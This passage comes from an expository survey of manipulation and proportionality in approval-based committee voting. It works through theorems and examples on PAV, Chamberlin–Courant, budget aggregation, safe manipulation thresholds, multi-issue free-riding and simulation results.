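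The argument also limits lotteries that allow some risk of leaving a voter unrepresented. When the ballots are a, b and c, the probabilities of the three committees add up to 1, so at least one committee has probability 1/3 or more. In the corresponding starting election, a strategyproof lottery must leave the lone voter unrepresented with probability at least 1/3.

### When voters propose whole divisions

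Approval ballots cannot express preferred proportions, such as 80% of a budget for roads and 20% for parks. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan (2021) study rules under which each voter proposes a complete division of the budget. They assume that each voter wants the outcome to be as close as possible to their own proposal, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences across all items. For example, spending 10 percentage points too much on roads and 10 too little on parks is a distance of 20.

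Under these preferences, a suitable rule that minimises the sum of voters' distances is strategyproof and efficient, but it favours majorities. If six voters want everything for a and four want everything for b, the rule gives the whole budget to a. Freeman and colleagues' proportionality requirement applies when every voter assigns the whole budget to a single item. Each item should then get a share of the budget equal to its share of the voters, so here a should get 60% and b 40%.

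Their independent markets rule achieves this with medians. For each item, it takes the median of the n voters' figures and n + 1 artificial figures: 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, with any figure above 1 reduced to 1. The rule uses the same t for every item and increases it from zero until the medians add up to 1. If each voter assigns everything to a single item, an item with s supporters has a median of st. These medians add up to nt, so t must be 1/n and the item gets s/n.

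Lying doesn't bring the outcome closer to a voter's true preferences. If t stayed at the value it has when everyone is honest, misreporting a figure could only move that median away from the voter's true figure or leave it where it is. The voter's distance from the outcome would therefore grow by the total of these movements. If the medians then no longer add up to 1, t must change, which moves all of them in the same direction. The total of these corrections cannot exceed the total of the first movements, so they can at most cancel the increase in the voter's distance.

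The independent markets rule is also inefficient. Suppose one of two voters proposes 80% for a and 20% for b, and the other proposes 80% for a and 20% for c. The rule stops at t = 0.3 and gives a 60%, b 20% and c 20%, although both voters wanted 80% for a. Giving a 80% and the other two 10% each would halve each voter's distance from the outcome. A later theorem shows that, with more than two items, no rule can in general be efficient, strategyproof and proportional in this sense.

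The guarantee that voters cannot gain by lying also depends heavily on the assumed preferences. A voter who cares twice as much about roads as about parks can gain from a lie that moves the roads budget closer to their ideal and the parks budget further away by the same amount. The proof fails in this case because it relies on equal movements in different items cancelling out.

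## Which voters and groups can be protected

Rules for dividing a unit into shares can be both proportional and strategyproof because a popular candidate can receive any fraction of the unit. On a committee, a candidate gets a whole seat or none, so in the elections that Peters's theorem covers, every proportional rule lets some voters gain by lying. A rule may still be able to remove that incentive for certain voters, such as those who approve of no one on the committee or those whose opinions follow party lines.

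### Voters with no approved member

*Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* proposes a guarantee called strategyproofness for unrepresented voters. If a voter's honest ballot leads to a committee with no member they approve of, they cannot get one by casting any other ballot, including one with false approvals. The guarantee is the same whether voters compare committees by the number of approved members or by whether one committee's set of approved members contains the other's, because going from none to some is an improvement by either measure.

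The paper gives two reasons for starting with voters who have no approved candidate on the committee. These voters have nothing to lose by lying, while a represented voter might lose their representation. It is also clearer that a voter benefits from a first approved member than from an additional one.

Under a Thiele rule, an unrepresented voter, who approves of no elected candidate, can gain only by adding false approvals. Such a voter has no elected favourite to hide, so they cannot free-ride. Leaving the candidates they do approve of off the ballot does not change the winning committee's score and can only lower the scores of committees they would prefer.

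PAV sometimes rewards this. Suppose ten voters fill two seats. Two voters approve each of the pairs ac, ad, bc and bd, one approves cd, and one approves only a. With honest ballots, PAV elects cd with a score of 9.5, while ab scores 9, and the voter who approves only a is unrepresented. If this voter reports ab instead, the false approval of b raises the voter's contribution to ab's score from 1 point to 1.5. The committee ab then ties with cd at 9.5 and wins on alphabetical order.

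Under Chamberlin–Courant, this exaggeration has no effect, because only a voter's first approved member counts. Suppose an honest ballot elects W, which contains nobody the voter approves, and the voter tries to elect W′, which contains someone they do approve, by lying. The honest ballot already adds nothing to W's score and a full point to W′'s, so a lie cannot lower the first contribution or raise the second. W therefore stays ahead of W′, either on score or, if they were tied, in the tie-breaking order, and W′ cannot win.

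The paper also proves that Chamberlin–Courant is the only Thiele rule that satisfies both this guarantee and weak representation for all numbers of voters, parties and seats. AV satisfies the guarantee but not weak representation. For every other Thiele rule, the proof uses either the ten-voter election or a larger version of it, depending on which weight first falls below 1. These results also hold for ordinary committees, where each candidate can fill only one seat.

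Sequential Thiele rules fill the seats one at a time, each time adding the candidate who raises the score most. All of them except AV violate the guarantee. Under sequential PAV, for example, an unrepresented voter can gain by changing the order in which candidates are chosen. Suppose there are two seats and 23 voters, of whom six approve a and c, six approve a and d, six approve only c, and five approve only d. Candidates a and c tie for the first seat with 12 approvals each. If the tie is broken in favor of a, c beats d for the second seat by 9 points to 8, and the five voters who approve only d are unrepresented. If one of them also approves c, c wins the first seat with 13 approvals, and d beats a for the second by 10.5 points to 9.

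| | First seat | Second seat | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | a 12, c 12, d 11: **a** wins on alphabetical order | c 9, d 8: **c** wins | ac |
| One d voter reports only c | c 13, a 12, d 10: **c** wins | d 10, a 9: **d** wins | cd |

The manipulator helps c win the first seat, which halves the weight of the six ac voters when the rule compares a and d for the second. Because a did not win the first seat, the ad voters still count in full for d, who now wins the second. Chamberlin–Courant compares whole committees, so a voter cannot influence its outcome by changing the order in which candidates win seats.

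The paper finds that all methods in a party-based family except AV also fail to protect unrepresented voters, although many of them satisfy strong proportionality requirements. Methods in this family repeatedly pick the party with the most remaining supporters, record the number of these supporters as the party's weight and set them aside. They then divide the seats according to the weights, for example with the D'Hondt method.

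### The cost of this guarantee

Chamberlin–Courant can offer this protection because it counts only whether a voter has at least one approved member on the committee. As a result, a group's size stops counting once the group has one seat. In the 100-voter election from the first section, the 66 supporters of abc get one of the three seats, as many as a single voter gets.

The problem is worse when parties can hold several seats. With five parties and 100 seats, every committee that includes all five parties has the highest possible Chamberlin–Courant score, and tie-breaking decides who gets the other 95 seats. The paper calls Chamberlin–Courant an attractive way out of the impossibility, except when there are more seats than parties. It seems suitable for choosing a varied set of films, where each viewer mainly needs one they like, but not for electing a parliament.

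The guarantee also does not prevent one voter's lie from leaving another voter unrepresented. In the earlier free-riding example for Chamberlin–Courant, a voter who already has an approved committee member lies to gain another, and the supporter of c loses their only representative. That supporter then cannot benefit from lying.

The paper leaves open whether any rule can combine this guarantee with weak proportional representation, which gives several seats to a party with enough exclusive supporters. It also suggests studying guarantees between this one and full strategyproofness.

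### Why AV is hard to replace

AV protects every voter, not only unrepresented ones, so one might look for a more proportional rule that does the same. In *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting* (2018), Lackner and Skowron examined a broad class of scoring rules, which they call counting rules. Under a counting rule, each voter's contribution to a committee's score depends on how many committee members the voter approves and on how many candidates the voter approves in total. Thiele rules are the counting rules that ignore the total number of approvals. Satisfaction Approval Voting takes that total into account by splitting each voter's single point equally among all the candidates they approve.

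These rules can return ties, so the paper compares sets of winning committees by stochastic dominance. For each number ℓ, it calculates the fraction of winning committees that contain at least ℓ candidates the voter approves. A lie succeeds if it raises at least one of these fractions and lowers none. A voter who expects a fair lottery among the tied committees would prefer the resulting set. For rules that always return one committee, ruling out such lies is the same as cardinality-strategyproofness.

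Lackner and Skowron prove that AV is the only counting rule that is strategyproof in this sense, apart from the trivial rule under which all committees always tie. For Thiele rules, the main idea is to compare two committees, W and W′, that tie for first place and differ in only one candidate. Suppose a voter approves x members of W, including the one who is not on W′. If the voter hides an approved candidate who is on both committees, W loses the weight of the x-th approved member, while W′ loses the weight of the (x − 1)-th.

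If later members carry less weight, W′ loses more and W wins alone. If later members carry more weight, the voter can get the same result by falsely approving a candidate who is on both committees. Only constant weights, which AV uses, avoid both problems. In the free-riding example from the second section, an abd voter who hides b takes 1/3 of a point from the committee abd and 1/2 from abc. The declining weights that help minorities under PAV therefore always create an incentive to free-ride in some election.

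The paper also divides resistance to lying into two simpler properties:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two committees does not change when a voter approves an additional candidate who is on neither. Thiele rules are the only counting rules with this property.
- Monotonicity: approving an additional member of a committee never makes that committee fall behind another. The only counting rules with this property are those that score a committee by how many of each voter's approved candidates it leaves out.

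Satisfaction Approval Voting violates the first property. Suppose there is one seat and the ballots are ab, acd and e. Candidate e wins with 1 point, ahead of a with 1/2 + 1/3. If the first voter hides b, who had no chance of winning, a gets 1 + 1/3 and wins.

AV is the only non-trivial counting rule with both properties. The number of a voter's approved candidates left off the committee is the number she approves minus the number of those elected, so minimizing total omissions is the same as maximizing total approvals.

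Outside this class, other rules besides AV are strategyproof. Lackner and Skowron mention dictatorships and a more reasonable rule that assigns voters and candidates to districts in advance and uses AV to fill a fixed number of seats in each. This rule can guarantee seats to every region, but not to groups spread across regions. Suppose nine voters live in three equal districts with one seat each, and one voter in each district approves only a. These three voters make up a full quota, but only the one in a's district can help elect a. If the other two voters in that district approve only b, who also runs there, b wins the seat.

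Even AV can be manipulated under some tie-breaking rules. In one of the paper's examples, two voters with ballots ab and cd fill three seats. The tie-breaking order ranks whole committees, with abe first and acd second. With honest ballots, e has no approvals, so abe is not among the tied committees and acd wins. If the first voter also approves e, abe joins the tie and wins, which gives that voter two members they honestly approve of instead of one. Breaking ties by a fixed order of candidates prevents this.

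### When opinions follow party lines

Thiele rules reward free-riding in some elections, but not necessarily in all those that matter in practice. Every manipulation in the circle of fourteen profiles in Peters's proof starts from true opinions that overlap without being identical. *Manipulability of Thiele Methods on Party-List Profiles* (Botan, 2021) instead studies party-list profiles, in which any two voters' true opinions are either identical or disjoint. A manipulator may still report any ballot, including one that mixes parties.

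The paper leaves ties unbroken and considers different ways in which a voter could compare sets of tied committees. It obtains three results:

- A voter never gains by keeping all their true approvals and adding false ones, or by reporting only candidates they do not approve. This holds for every way of comparing tied sets that meets one very weak condition.
- A voter never gains by free-riding if they are cautious in the sense of the previous theorem on ties, or if they compare tied sets in one of several other standard ways.
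- An optimist, who judges a set by its best committee, never gains from any lie.

For voters who are not optimists, these results do not cover lies that both drop some true approvals and add false ones.

An example with three seats and the ballots abc, abc, d and e shows why free-riding fails. Under PAV, nine committees tie with 4 points each. Six of them give the first voter two approved members, and three give only one. If this voter leaves c off the ballot, only abd, abe, ade and bde remain tied. The two better committees, abd and abe, could already have won with honest ballots, and the two worse ones can still win. Botan shows that this always happens when free-riding leads to a committee the voter would prefer to one of the original winners. If a fair lottery broke the tie, the lie would hurt the voter by lowering the chance of two approved members from 2/3 to 1/2.

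A fixed tie-breaking order can make free-riding possible again. If the order puts cde first and abd second, honest voting elects cde, but a voter can change the winner to abd by hiding their approval of c. This requires an unusual order of whole committees. If the order comes from a ranking of candidates, then putting cde ahead of bcd means that e ranks ahead of b. The committee ade then also comes ahead of abd, so hiding c no longer gets abd elected.

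Botan sees these results as an argument for open-list elections, in which voters can approve candidates from different parties. If a closed list would have let all voters express their true opinions, opening the lists does not introduce a new risk of manipulation. But this guarantee requires all voters to follow party lines, and the main reason to open the lists is that some do not. Once those voters' ballots overlap with others, the guarantee no longer applies, even to voters loyal to one party.

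### Candidates on a line

A less restrictive assumption is that the candidates lie along a line, such as from left to right, and each voter approves a consecutive group of them. Similar assumptions avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for ranked ballots. For example, if every voter likes candidates less the further they are to either side of the voter's favourite, a rule can elect the median favourite. A voter whose favourite is left of the median can only move the median right by lying, so lying doesn't help.

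Peters's computer search found no impossibility in small elections of this kind, but the result does not provide a usable rule or apply to large elections. Peters calls finding a proportional rule that voters cannot manipulate on this domain an exciting goal for future work.

Any such rule would have to rely on a line fixed in advance. If each profile could have its own line, the proof for three voters would still work, because each of its profiles fits on some line. For example, the ballots ab, ac and d fit on the line b, a, c, d. But the proof also uses the ballot ad, and a cannot be next to b, c and d on the same line.

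The familiar proportional rules don't become strategyproof on a line. In the free-riding example for PAV, the ballots abc and abd and the false ballot d are all intervals on the line c, a, b, d. Botan makes this point with a relabelled version of the same election. The Chamberlin–Courant example with ballots ab, a, a, a and c also fits on a line, in the order b, a, c. A suitable rule would therefore have to use the candidates' positions in a way these rules do not.

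### Groups that act together

The discussion so far has considered only one voter misreporting at a time. Caragiannis and colleagues distinguish two forms of resistance to misreporting by groups, assuming that voters judge a committee by how many of its members they approve. A rule is weakly group-strategyproof if no group can misreport in a way that makes all its voters better off. It is strongly group-strategyproof if no group can misreport in a way that makes one of its voters better off without making another worse off. The strong version therefore also rules out cases where a voter lies to help someone else but gains nothing.

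AV fails the strong version because a voter may not care which of two approved candidates wins. Suppose three voters with ballots abc, bc and ac fill two seats. AV elects a and c, with a winning the tie against b. If the first voter leaves a off the ballot, AV elects b and c. The group here is the first two voters. The first still has two approved members, and the second now has two instead of one. The third voter, who is outside the group, goes from two to one.

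Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, with m candidates and any committee size k from 1 to m − 2, no unanimous rule is strongly group-strategyproof. Unanimity requires only that if all voters approve exactly the same k candidates, those candidates win.

The first step of the proof shows that such a rule would have to be Pareto efficient. If it elected a committee when another was better for some voter and worse for nobody, all the voters could report exactly the better committee. By unanimity, the rule would then have to elect that committee, so the voters would have successfully manipulated it together.

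The next step uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s. It concerns rules that choose a single winner from strict rankings of at least three candidates. If every candidate can win under some profile and no voter can gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's first choice always wins. The theorem does not apply directly to approval ballots because they are not strict rankings, and AV is a counterexample to its conclusion for such ballots.

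The proof replaces each ranking with a group of approval ballots. A voter who ranks a, b, c becomes two approval voters, one who approves a and one who approves both a and b. To fill k seats, the proof adds k − 1 extra candidates whom everyone approves. An efficient rule must elect all of these, which leaves one seat for a, b or c. Any suitable committee rule therefore gives a rule for choosing one winner from rankings.

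Suppose the voter who ranks a, b, c could change the winner from c to b by submitting a false ranking. In the approval election, the corresponding two voters could make the same change by lying together. The one who approves a and b would gain, and the one who approves only a would lose nothing. A strongly group-strategyproof rule does not allow this, so the ranking rule must be strategyproof. Every candidate can win, since efficiency requires the rule to elect a candidate whom everyone ranks first. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the ranking rule is a dictatorship.

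The contradiction comes from letting the dictator be indifferent. Among the approval voters that represent the dictator, one approves only the dictator's first choice, apart from the extra candidates. If this voter approves only a, then a wins, and if they approve only b, then b wins. Suppose the voter truly approves both, while one other voter approves only a and another only b. If the rule elects a, the indifferent voter can report only b, so that b wins. If it elects anyone else, they can report only a, so that a wins. Either way, the false report helps the new winner's supporter without hurting the indifferent voter, so the two have successfully manipulated as a group.

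The theorem does not cover elections with two candidates and one seat, where a rule can elect a unless someone approves only b and nobody approves only a. No group can manipulate this rule, even by doing favours, although it lets a single voter who approves only a overrule everyone else. The proof also depends on indifference. If all voters had to approve exactly k candidates, a rule could elect the candidates on one fixed voter's ballot, and this dictator could never do anyone a favour without giving up an approved member.

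Caragiannis and colleagues extend the result to several related problems. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on projects to fund, it applies if all projects cost the same and the rule must fund as many as the budget allows. It is not known whether the result still holds when residents may not approve more projects than the budget can cover. It also applies when several people label the same data points and a mechanism must choose a classifier that marks exactly k of the points as positive. Even a mechanism that chooses at random among strongly group-strategyproof rules will sometimes return a wrong classifier when everyone submits identical labels that some available classifier fits perfectly.

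Failing the strong requirement is not a serious objection to AV on its own, since voters who gain nothing from a manipulation may have little reason to join it. But AV also fails the weak requirement, which is more worrying. Suppose five voters fill three seats, with ballots a, b, c, def and def. Honest voting elects d, e and f with two approvals each, and the first three voters get no member they approve. If those three voters all report abc instead, a, b and c get three approvals each and take all the seats. Each of the three gains an approved member, and the other two voters lose all three of theirs.

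Some dictatorships satisfy the weak requirement. They elect as many candidates as possible from the ballot of one fixed voter, the dictator, and use a fixed order to choose among those candidates or fill any remaining seats. The dictator already has the best possible result, so no successful group can include them, and no group without the dictator can change the outcome.

PAV fails even the weak requirement, because a single voter can manipulate it and counts as a group of one. But in the election with five voters, the pact that works under AV does not change the result under PAV. With alphabetical tie-breaking, PAV elects a, b and d whether the first three voters report honestly or all report abc.

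## How much a voter must know to manipulate safely

A voting rule fails strategyproofness if a lie benefits a voter against even one combination of other ballots. A voter who doesn't know those ballots may end up worse off by telling the same lie. Suppose four voters fill two seats under PAV, with ties broken alphabetically. One of them approves b and c but considers reporting only c.

| Other three ballots | Committee if the voter reports bc | Committee if the voter reports c | Effect of the lie |
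|---|---|---|---|
| b, b, ab | ab | bc | The voter gains c |
| a, b, c | bc | ac | The voter loses b |

With the ballots in the first row, b wins without this voter's approval, so withholding it is ordinary free-riding. With the ballots in the second row, b needs that approval to stay ahead of a.

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a manipulation safe if it never leaves the voter worse off than voting honestly, whatever the ballots unknown to the voter contain, and profitable if it leaves the voter better off for at least one combination of those ballots. A voter who refuses all risk manipulates only when the manipulation is both safe and profitable.

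The RAT-degree (short for risk-avoiding truthfulness) is the smallest number of other people's reports that a participant must know before some lie can be both safe and profitable. If no number is enough, the degree is n, the number of participants, so strategyproof rules have degree n. A degree of 0 means that someone can lie safely and profitably while knowing nothing about the others' reports.

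Auctions illustrate the range of possible degrees. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, an honest bidder never makes a profit, so bidding slightly below their true value is safe and sometimes profitable. This auction has degree 0. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, honesty is always optimal and the degree is n. Hartman and colleagues show that charging a weighted average of the two highest bids gives a degree of n − 1. This auction is not strategyproof, but a bidder must know every other bid to lie safely.

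The measure assumes the best case for the manipulator. A degree of 5 means that knowing a particular set of five reports, with favorable contents, is enough to manipulate safely, but knowing a different five may not help.

### The threshold under PAV

Sinay and Gonen apply this idea to committees in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026). They consider only lies in which a voter leaves out candidates they approve of, and they compare committees by supersets, as Peters does. Such a lie is safe if the voter never loses an approved member whom an honest ballot would have elected. It is profitable if the voter sometimes keeps all those members and gains another approved member.

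Two bounds have been proved for PAV with n voters and k seats. A voter who knows ⌈n/k⌉ other ballots (the quota, rounded up) can sometimes drop a candidate from their own ballot safely and profitably. A voter who knows at most ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ − 1 other ballots (with the fraction rounded down) never can. With 1,000 voters and nine seats, safe manipulation is therefore impossible for a voter who knows 99 or fewer other ballots and sometimes possible for one who knows 112.

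To see why knowing 112 other ballots is enough, suppose a voter approves a and b and knows that 112 others approve only a. Those 112 voters make up a full quota, so PAV elects a regardless of the other ballots. Leaving a off the ballot also cannot stop b from being elected, because with a already on the committee, electing b adds 1 to the score from a ballot that lists only b, but only 1/2 from an honest ballot.

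Dropping a helps the voter if the race for the last seat is close. Suppose the other 887 voters approve one candidate each, with 112 for each of seven further candidates, 51 for b and 52 for c. Candidate a and those seven take eight seats. If the voter votes honestly, c beats b for the ninth seat by 52 to 51.5. If the voter leaves a off the ballot, b and c tie at 52, and b wins the alphabetical tie-break.

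Now suppose the voter knows only 99 ballots. The best case for the voter is that all 99 approve only a and that ties go to a. Even then, the other 900 voters might all approve the same eight candidates, and 892 of them might also approve another candidate, x. With those eight on the committee, each of the 892 adds 1/9 for x, about 99.1 in total, while the known voters add 99 for a. The voter's honest approval adds at least another 1/9 for a, which is enough to tie or beat x, so a is elected. If the voter withholds that approval, x is elected instead.

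The full proof constructs a similar trap for any 99 known ballots and any dropped candidates. This particular trap cannot be built with 100 known ballots, because x would then need 901 supporters and only 899 unknown voters remain.

The two theorems leave a gap between 99 and 112 known ballots, but PAV's exact threshold in this election is 100 with alphabetical tie-breaking. PAV always elects a candidate if more than n/(k + 1) voters approve only that candidate, as stated in the section on the 2018 theorem. Here n/(k + 1) is 100, so 101 known ballots guarantee a's seat. Exactly 100 are enough when ties go to a, because a can then do no worse than tie. Sinay and Gonen give a similar example with six voters and two seats, in which two known ballots are enough.

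Because the threshold is close to n/k, a voter needs to know fewer ballots as the committee grows. Those ballots must also agree, so Sinay and Gonen go too far in concluding that anyone with a reliable picture of about a tenth of the voters can safely manipulate PAV in an election for ten seats. If that tenth scatters its support over many candidates, it guarantees nobody a seat. Even general agreement on a may not be enough. If each known supporter of a also approves one other candidate, that supporter may add only 1/2 for a, and 201 such supporters are then needed to guarantee that a wins a seat in the nine-seat election.

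The immunity result covers only voters who manipulate by dropping approved candidates from their ballots and who refuse to trade one approved committee member for others. A voter who just counts approved members, or who is willing to add false approvals, might find a safe lie with less information. Sinay and Gonen leave open whether this is possible.

### Giving up some representation

A rule can raise this threshold by promising less to small groups. Sinay and Gonen propose a family of Thiele rules, which they call d-RPAV, in which a voter's j-th approved member counts

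d/(j + d − 1),

where d is at least 1. Setting d = 1 gives PAV. With d = 3, the weights are 1, 3/4, 3/5, 1/2 and so on. As d grows, they all approach 1 and the rule approaches AV.

Flatter weights make it harder to be sure that a candidate will win. In the trap above, each unknown voter already approved eight committee members and could add only 1/9 to the outsider's score. With d = 3, the same voter adds 3/11, so candidate a needs many more known supporters before the manipulator can be sure it wins a seat.

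Sinay and Gonen prove that these rules resist safe drops by any voter who knows at most ⌊dn/(k + 2d − 1)⌋ − 1 ballots. They also prove a weaker form of justified representation: in any group of at least d quotas who share an approved candidate, someone approves an elected member. In the election with 1,000 voters and nine seats, setting d = 3 raises this limit from 99 known ballots to 213, but the representation guarantee then covers only groups of at least 334 voters, three times the usual quota.

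The true loss of proportionality is smaller, because the proof of the guarantee uses a loose upper bound. It repeats the swap argument for PAV from the first section, but allows each represented voter to contribute up to d, instead of 1, to the sum of the losses from removing each member. With nine seats and d = 3, a voter contributes at most 9 × 3/11, or about 2.45, rather than 3.

Suppose 215 voters share an approved candidate and none of them has an approved member. By this figure, the other 785 voters contribute at most 785 × 27/11 to the sum, so removing the weakest of the nine members lowers the score by at most 785 × 3/11, or about 214.1. Electing the shared candidate instead adds 215. The original committee therefore did not have the highest score, so a group of 215 such voters can never go unrepresented. The same calculation for other values of d gives the fourth column below.

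| d | First three weights | Group covered by the published guarantee | Smallest group that is always represented | Known ballots the rule resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 112 | 101 | 99 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 223 | 167 | 165 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 334 | 215 | 213 |
| 9 | 1, 9/10, 9/11 | 1,000 | 347 | 345 |

The last two columns are almost the same because the guarantee makes free-riding safe. Once the known ballots guarantee a candidate's election, a voter can drop that candidate without risk, and a rule that guarantees seats to smaller groups reaches this point with fewer known ballots. Within this family, improving one number always worsens the other.

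Groups that still get a seat also lose some of their share. Suppose 790 voters approve one list of nine candidates and 210 approve another. PAV gives the larger group seven seats and the smaller group two. With d = 3, the larger group's ninth candidate adds 790 × 3/11, or about 215, to the score, while the smaller group's first candidate would add 210. The larger group therefore takes all nine seats, although the smaller group has almost two quotas of voters.

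The resistance stays below half the electorate however large d becomes. Sinay and Gonen conjecture that no reasonable rule except AV can do better, though they have not yet defined "reasonable". If a majority approves only a, AV and every rule in the family elect a, so a voter can safely drop a under any of them. Under AV, however, the voter gains nothing by doing so.

Other proportional rules may be much easier to manipulate safely than PAV. Sinay and Gonen cite concurrent work in which Ai and Tao find that knowing a single ballot can be enough for a variant of the Method of Equal Shares. They also find a safe manipulation with ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 known ballots for the version of Chamberlin–Courant that fills seats one at a time. These results rest on slightly different assumptions from those for PAV, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

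### Free-riding across several decisions

Voters can also free-ride when a group makes a series of separate decisions, as a faculty council or sports club does over a year. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies elections in which each issue has its own candidates and one winner. A voter's satisfaction is the number of issues on which they approve the winner. To be fair over the whole series, a rule can give more weight to voters who have lost on other issues. A voter can exploit this by opposing a candidate they like who will win anyway, which makes them appear less satisfied than they are.

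Lackner and colleagues prove that this can benefit a voter under every Thiele rule except the one that elects the candidate with the most approvals on each issue. The result holds whether the rule optimises over all issues together or decides them one after another. It also holds for a second large class of rules that weight voters by how their satisfaction ranks within the group.

When a rule decides the issues in sequence, however, a free-rider can end up worse off, even if lying about an issue doesn't change that issue's result. In one of the paper's examples, five voters decide five issues. On each issue, the rule picks the candidate that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter, and ties go to a. Everyone approves a on the second issue, but voter 1 reports b instead. Bold type marks the winners whom voter 1 truly approves.

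| Issue | True approvals of voters 1 to 5 | Winner if all are honest | Winner after voter 1's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, b, b, a, a | a | a |
| 2 | a, a, a, a, a | **a** | **a** |
| 3 | b, a, a, b, b | a | **b** |
| 4 | b, b, c, a, a | **b** | a |
| 5 | b, a, b, b, b | **b** | a |

The lie wins voter 1 the third issue, because they appear to have won nothing on the first two. Voters 1, 2 and 3 then each appear to have won once. On the fourth and fifth issues, no candidate has the approval of all three, so the lowest satisfaction stays at 1 whichever candidate wins, and candidate a wins both ties. If voter 1 is honest, they lose the third issue and become the only voter with a single win. The rule then has to favour them on the fourth issue, and they also win the fifth. The lie reduces their satisfaction from 3 to 2.

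The leximin rule does not carry this risk. It is a counterpart of the egalitarian rule for shares, and it considers all issues together and gives priority to the least satisfied voters. Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding under this rule can help a voter but never hurt them, provided that the candidate they pretend to oppose still wins. The voter therefore needs to know only that the candidate will win without their support.

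Even a voter who knows every ballot may struggle to work out whether lying will help. Many of the problems involved are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For Thiele rules that optimise over all issues, even determining who wins a given issue is NP-hard. If a polling agency announces the winner, it is still NP-hard to determine whether a supporter can oppose that candidate without making them lose.

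Sequential rules are easier to predict, because anyone with the ballots can calculate the winners one issue at a time. Choosing where to lie is harder. A voter who could free-ride on any of 30 issues has about a billion combinations to consider, and each lie can change the later results. For sequential PAV and the rule in the table, deciding whether any combination helps is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

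### How far ignorance and complexity protect a rule

These results suggest that proportional rules might be safer in practice than the impossibility theorems imply, because voters know too little or cannot do the calculations. How much this protects them depends on the election.

Voters often have some of the information they need. Sinay and Gonen mention polled districts, union branches and organised blocs as possible sources. PAV treats all voters alike, so a manipulator doesn't have to know who will cast which ballot. In the nine-seat election, it is enough to know that at least 101 of the 1,000 voters will approve only a. If a poll estimates the share of such voters at 20%, with a margin of error of three percentage points, the true number is very likely to be at least 170. The definition of a safe lie requires certainty, which a poll cannot provide, but few voters would worry about the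 remaining risk.

Repeated elections give voters even better information. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025) note that some blockchains hold committee elections every day to choose validators. If most participants keep the same ballot each day and the results are public, a voter can use yesterday's election to predict today's well.

This information can become unreliable if many voters act on it. People who approve only candidate a have nothing to gain by dropping a, so their support is dependable. But a poll of a's overall popularity also includes people who approve other candidates, and each of them has the same reason to drop a and rely on others to elect a. Dropping a may be safe for one voter, but a can lose if many supporters do it. This may be how Albert Todd nearly lost his seat in Kalamazoo.

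Computational hardness is a weaker defence. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real elections are small enough to solve completely. With 15 candidates and five seats, for example, there are only 3,003 possible committees. The organisers of a PAV election must compute the winning committee, so a voter who knows the other ballots can use the same software to compare the results of an honest ballot and a false one. Under a sequential rule, it is easy to check whether a single lie helps, and a voter can gain without finding the best combination of lies.

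Lackner and colleagues acknowledge that modern solvers make computational hardness an imperfect barrier. They argue that free-riding is attractive mainly because it is simple, and that someone able to solve hard problems would have no reason to limit themselves to it. This is fair for elaborate schemes, but the safe drop under PAV takes almost no calculation, since the voter only has to count a's exclusive supporters and compare the number with n/(k + 1).

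The remaining protection is the fear of a bad result, which depends on how much risk a voter will accept. A lie that helps in 99 cases and hurts in one is not safe by the formal definition, but many people would tell it. In simulations by Lackner and colleagues, among free rides that affected a voter's satisfaction, an average of 3.7% were harmful under sequential PAV and 17.2% under sequential leximin. They consider this risk significant, but at least under sequential PAV, it seems likely to deter only very cautious voters.

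Some voters have reasons to be cautious. A free-rider risks losing a committee member they approve of, and Lackner and colleagues add that others in a small group may notice the lie and hold it against the voter.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty itself also changes how voters behave. *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) reports an experiment in which simulated voters adjusted their strategies by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. With complete information, the voters learned to manipulate. Under uncertainty, they settled on simple cutoff strategies, which the paper describes as stable and fair but often worse for the group.

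## How often manipulation succeeds in simulations, experiments and elections

How well a rule resists manipulation in practice depends on how often a profitable lie exists, how much the liar gains, and how often people find the lie. Simulations mostly measure the first of these by generating random ballots, treating them as honest, and checking whether a voter could do better with a different ballot.

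### Profitable lies in random elections

In their 2018 paper, Lackner and Skowron simulated elections with 24 voters, eight candidates and four seats. In one set of 1,000 elections, every voter approved two candidates chosen at random, and in another set, every voter approved three. An election counted as manipulable if at least one voter could gain by casting a false ballot. They left ties unbroken and compared sets of tied committees by stochastic dominance, as in the paper's theorem about AV.

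| Rule | Manipulable elections, two approvals each | Manipulable elections, three approvals each |
|---|---|---|
| AV | 0% | 0% |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 65.9% | 84.8% |
| Sequential PAV | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| PAV | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| Satisfaction Approval Voting | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Minimax approval voting | 86.1% | 100% |
| Monroe's rule for approval ballots | 92.4% | 100% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 95.4% | 100% |

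Minimax approval voting counts the candidates on whom a committee and a ballot differ, and chooses the committee whose largest difference from any ballot is as small as possible. Every rule except approval voting (AV) was manipulable in most elections, and more often when voters approved three candidates.

Phragmén's rule was manipulable less often than PAV when voters approved two candidates and more often when they approved three, so the simulations do not show which rule is safer. With 1,000 elections per set, each percentage also has a margin of error of up to about three points.

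The gap between these two rules and Chamberlin–Courant is much larger. Lackner and Skowron suspected that rules are more manipulable the further they are from AV and the closer they are to Chamberlin–Courant. To test this, they simulated Thiele rules in which each further approved member counts 1/p as much as the one before. Setting p = 1 gives AV, and the rules approach Chamberlin–Courant as p grows. With 24 voters, six candidates and three seats, the share of manipulable elections rose with p, apart from small fluctuations.

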